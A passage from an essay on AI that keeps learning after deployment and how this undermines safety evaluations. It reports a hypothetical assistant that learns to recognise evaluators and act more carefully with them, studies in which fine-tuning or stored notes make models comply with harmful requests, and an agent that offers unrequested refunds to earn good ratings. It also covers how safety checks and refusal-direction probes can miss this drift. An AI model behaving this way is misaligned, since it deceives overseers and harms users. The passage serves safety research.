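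A simple probability calculation supports him. Suppose one consultant in a thousand meets a certain problem in a given year. With 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one of them meets it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 5,000 it is over 99%, so more agents barely raise it. Having a million agents helps only with much rarer problems, perhaps those that one consultant in a million meets in a year, and training on large batches tends to lose lessons that rare.

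Diminishing returns limit how much better the model gets at each job, but not how many jobs it can learn. A thousand agents in each of a thousand occupations would still teach it all of those occupations. It is less certain that a developer could put what the agents learned into one set of weights without the forgetting and drift seen in smaller experiments.

The computation required could also slow the process. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that training runs will soon use 10²⁷, or more than 3,000 lifetimes of calculation. If AI could learn as efficiently as the best people with a brain's amount of computation, companies would already have enough computers to build a vastly superhuman system almost immediately. He concludes that AI will either learn less from each example or need more computation to learn as much. In the second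 case, an AI that learned on the job might not become superintelligent very quickly.

Patel's argument therefore loses the most if copies don't learn in use, but the loss may be temporary. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the same essay, gave a 50% chance of flexible learning in use by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI systems to speed up AI research first. If he is right, very capable AI systems will develop learning in use, so its absence now is weak evidence about how dangerous those systems will be.

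### When a safety test goes out of date

If deployed models did learn, the risk would also change because safety tests rely on fixed weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a government institute now tests the same model that people later use. The results stay valid until the next version, when the institute can test again.

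The essay imagines a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it, and then learns from its users for six months. It learns more about attacks from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. Many users who object to a refusal turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to give in. It might also learn to recognise how evaluators ask questions, and be more careful with them than with anyone else. After six months, the original test results no longer describe the assistant, even though nobody has attacked it.

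The computer scientist Yejin Choi raised the same problem at Davos in January 2026, Transformer reported. She said that machine learning students learn that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin", and that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release. Testing the model constantly wouldn't necessarily help, because if it also learned from the evaluators' conversations, it could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer.

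Regulation would also be harder if copies learned in use. The Oxford essay notes that published descriptions of a model would go out of date, that a version name would no longer identify a single model, and that auditors would need continuous access. After an accident, investigators would struggle to tell whether the cause was the original training or something the model learned later.

In a 2026 column for Mint, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan wrote that regulators often use training computation as a sign of how capable a model is. A small model that kept learning could become dangerous while staying far below any computation threshold. He imagined a model trained continuously on a law firm's work that became exceptionally good at finding loopholes, which criminals could then exploit.

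Matthan compared AI developers to electricity companies, whose responsibility ends at the customer's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further learning, and whoever deployed the model would then be liable for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken. This could work if the solicitor's firm had its own weights and chose what the model learned from. It would work badly with shared weights, because what the model learned at a firm in Leeds could cause harm at a firm in Bristol, and neither firm could have foreseen it.

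Every copy of a fixed model has the same faults, so a trick that gets one copy to break its rules will probably work on the others. But testers can look for those faults before release. If copies learned live, one could pick up a new fault on a job after testing, and that fault could spread to all of them.

### Harmless lessons, less safe models

Experiments show that small models can become less safe even when the new training material is harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders. Before and after this training, they gave the models 240 harmful requests and used another model to judge whether the tested models complied.

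Llama complied with 5.8% of the requests at the start and 33.5% at the end, averaged over the six orders. Mistral's rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7%. Science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they came last, so a test of one update would have missed much of the damage.

The researchers then mixed 500 safety examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. In one version, the model practised refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones that sounded alarming. In another, it learned to match the original model's predictions on those examples. The table gives averages over three of the task orders. The "harmless" columns show how often the model wrongly refused requests that only sounded dangerous.

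| Training | Llama: harmful requests obeyed | Llama: harmless requests refused | Mistral: harmful requests obeyed | Mistral: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.8% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and good answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and the original's predictions | 4.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
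| Tasks and both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 60.5% |

Matching the original model's predictions kept both models close to where they started. That suits a model that was already safe, but Mistral kept most of its willingness to obey harmful requests. Practising good answers made Mistral much safer but also much less helpful. Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so a company that checked only how well the model did its job would have missed both problems.

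These were deliberate rounds of fine-tuning on small models, without the safety work that a large company would add. Ordinary releases also carry some of this risk, since developers revise their models repeatedly. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, warns that each round may weaken what earlier rounds established.

An agent with fixed weights can still become less safe if it learns through notes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent with 480 billion weights fix software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies that worked. With those notes in its context and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, compared with 99.4% without the notes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents that stored experience only from harmless household tasks quickly became easier to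 misuse, and none returned to its original level of safety.

An agent can also learn from its notes to please people in the wrong way. Elsewhere in the study by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent whose records linked refunds with good ratings began offering refunds nobody had asked for. The researchers wrote the records for most of these tests themselves, so the results show that this can happen but not how often.

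### Testing and undoing updates

A model can learn continually without changing in the middle of a conversation. A company can test each new version before releasing it, as Cursor does, and keep the old weights in case it needs to go back. Evaluators can keep their own conversations out of the training data.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested a method that checks a model after every round of training. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on medicine, then law, then code. With ordinary fine-tuning, its score on a combined safety measure fell from 91.4 to 43.6. With their method, it fell only to 85.2, and the model scored 61.4 on the new subjects, almost as high as the 62.7 it reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

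The method works partly by finding the directions in the weights that safe behaviour depends on and preventing updates along them. In the two-weight model, learning about court letters made the model get ordinary letters wrong because it lowered both weights. If training cannot change w₁, it lowers only w₂, from 0 to −1, and the model gets both kinds of letter right.

After each round, software gave the model 200 harmful requests. If the model refused noticeably fewer than before, it got brief extra safety training, which happened only three times in 15 rounds. The test took about five minutes, so it would fit easily into a cycle like Cursor's.

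However, a small test can miss slow change. When a model complies with about 6% of 240 harmful requests, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a rise of less than about four points between two independent tests could be chance. If each update added 0.1 points and updates came every five hours, the rate would rise by four points in just over eight days, but testing each version against the previous one would not reveal the rise. Detecting a single 0.1-point increase would take over 400,000 requests.

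Comparing each version with the one that evaluators originally approved makes the change easier to see. After 100 updates, the change would total ten points, which is obvious even with 240 requests. The Oxford essay suggests automatically sending a model back to the evaluators when it moves too far from its tested state, and keeping logs of what each update taught it.

It also suggests checking inside the model that the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. This could be faster than testing behaviour, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show that it could also mislead. They measured how far training had moved a direction in the model's internal activity that earlier research had closely tied to refusing, on a scale where 1 means that it hasn't moved. Mistral scored 0.976 after learning to match its original predictions, but still obeyed 46.7% of harmful requests. After practising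 good answers, it scored 0.718 and obeyed only 1.0%, so a check on this direction alone would have made the more dangerous version look safer.

Restoring old weights can't undo what a bad version did while in use, and it discards the useful lessons learned since those weights were saved.

### Should companies leave continual learning out?

In a 2026 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Dario Amodei suggested that AI might be safer if companies didn't build continual learning at all. Douthat asked whether millions of interacting agents might drift away from the values that developers had trained into them. New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) dates the interview to 12 February.

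Amodei answered that today's agents run on fixed weights. Running millions of them creates more situations in which something can go wrong, but it is the same agent each time, which he said had made the problem easier. He thought that learning on the job would create new problems for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and he doubted that such learning was necessary. He suggested that countries might agree to avoid it while still developing AI in other ways. He remained sceptical of such treaties but thought this one was at least worth considering.

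Fixed weights make it harder for malicious users to teach a model bad habits. Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert would rather companies didn't offer continual learning to the public at all, because it would give companies a fast, personal feedback loop with each user, like the one social media companies have. An agreement to keep weights fixed would also be fairly easy to check if inspectors could get access to the servers, because software can compute a short fingerprint of a model's weights that changes if any weight does.

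Getting companies to agree would be harder. The Oxford essay describes the commercial pressure for models that adapt as immense, and Matthan thinks a company will eventually release one. Amodei thought a solution might be only a year or two away. Anthropic and its competitors would have to hold back something they expect to be able to build and customers would pay for. They would be giving up a great deal if Patel is right about how much of a job people learn by doing it.

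It also isn't clear what an agreement should forbid. Companies already retrain their models on some of what users do, and the time between retrainings has shrunk from months to five hours in Cursor's case. Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, so there may be no single invention to ban. A rule against changing the weights after release would encourage companies to rely on notes instead. People can read and delete notes, but the notes made agents less safe in the experiments by Shao and colleagues.

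Karnofsky's argument would mostly still hold even under a perfectly enforced ban on learning in use, because a company could still run hundreds of millions of copies of a model with fixed weights.
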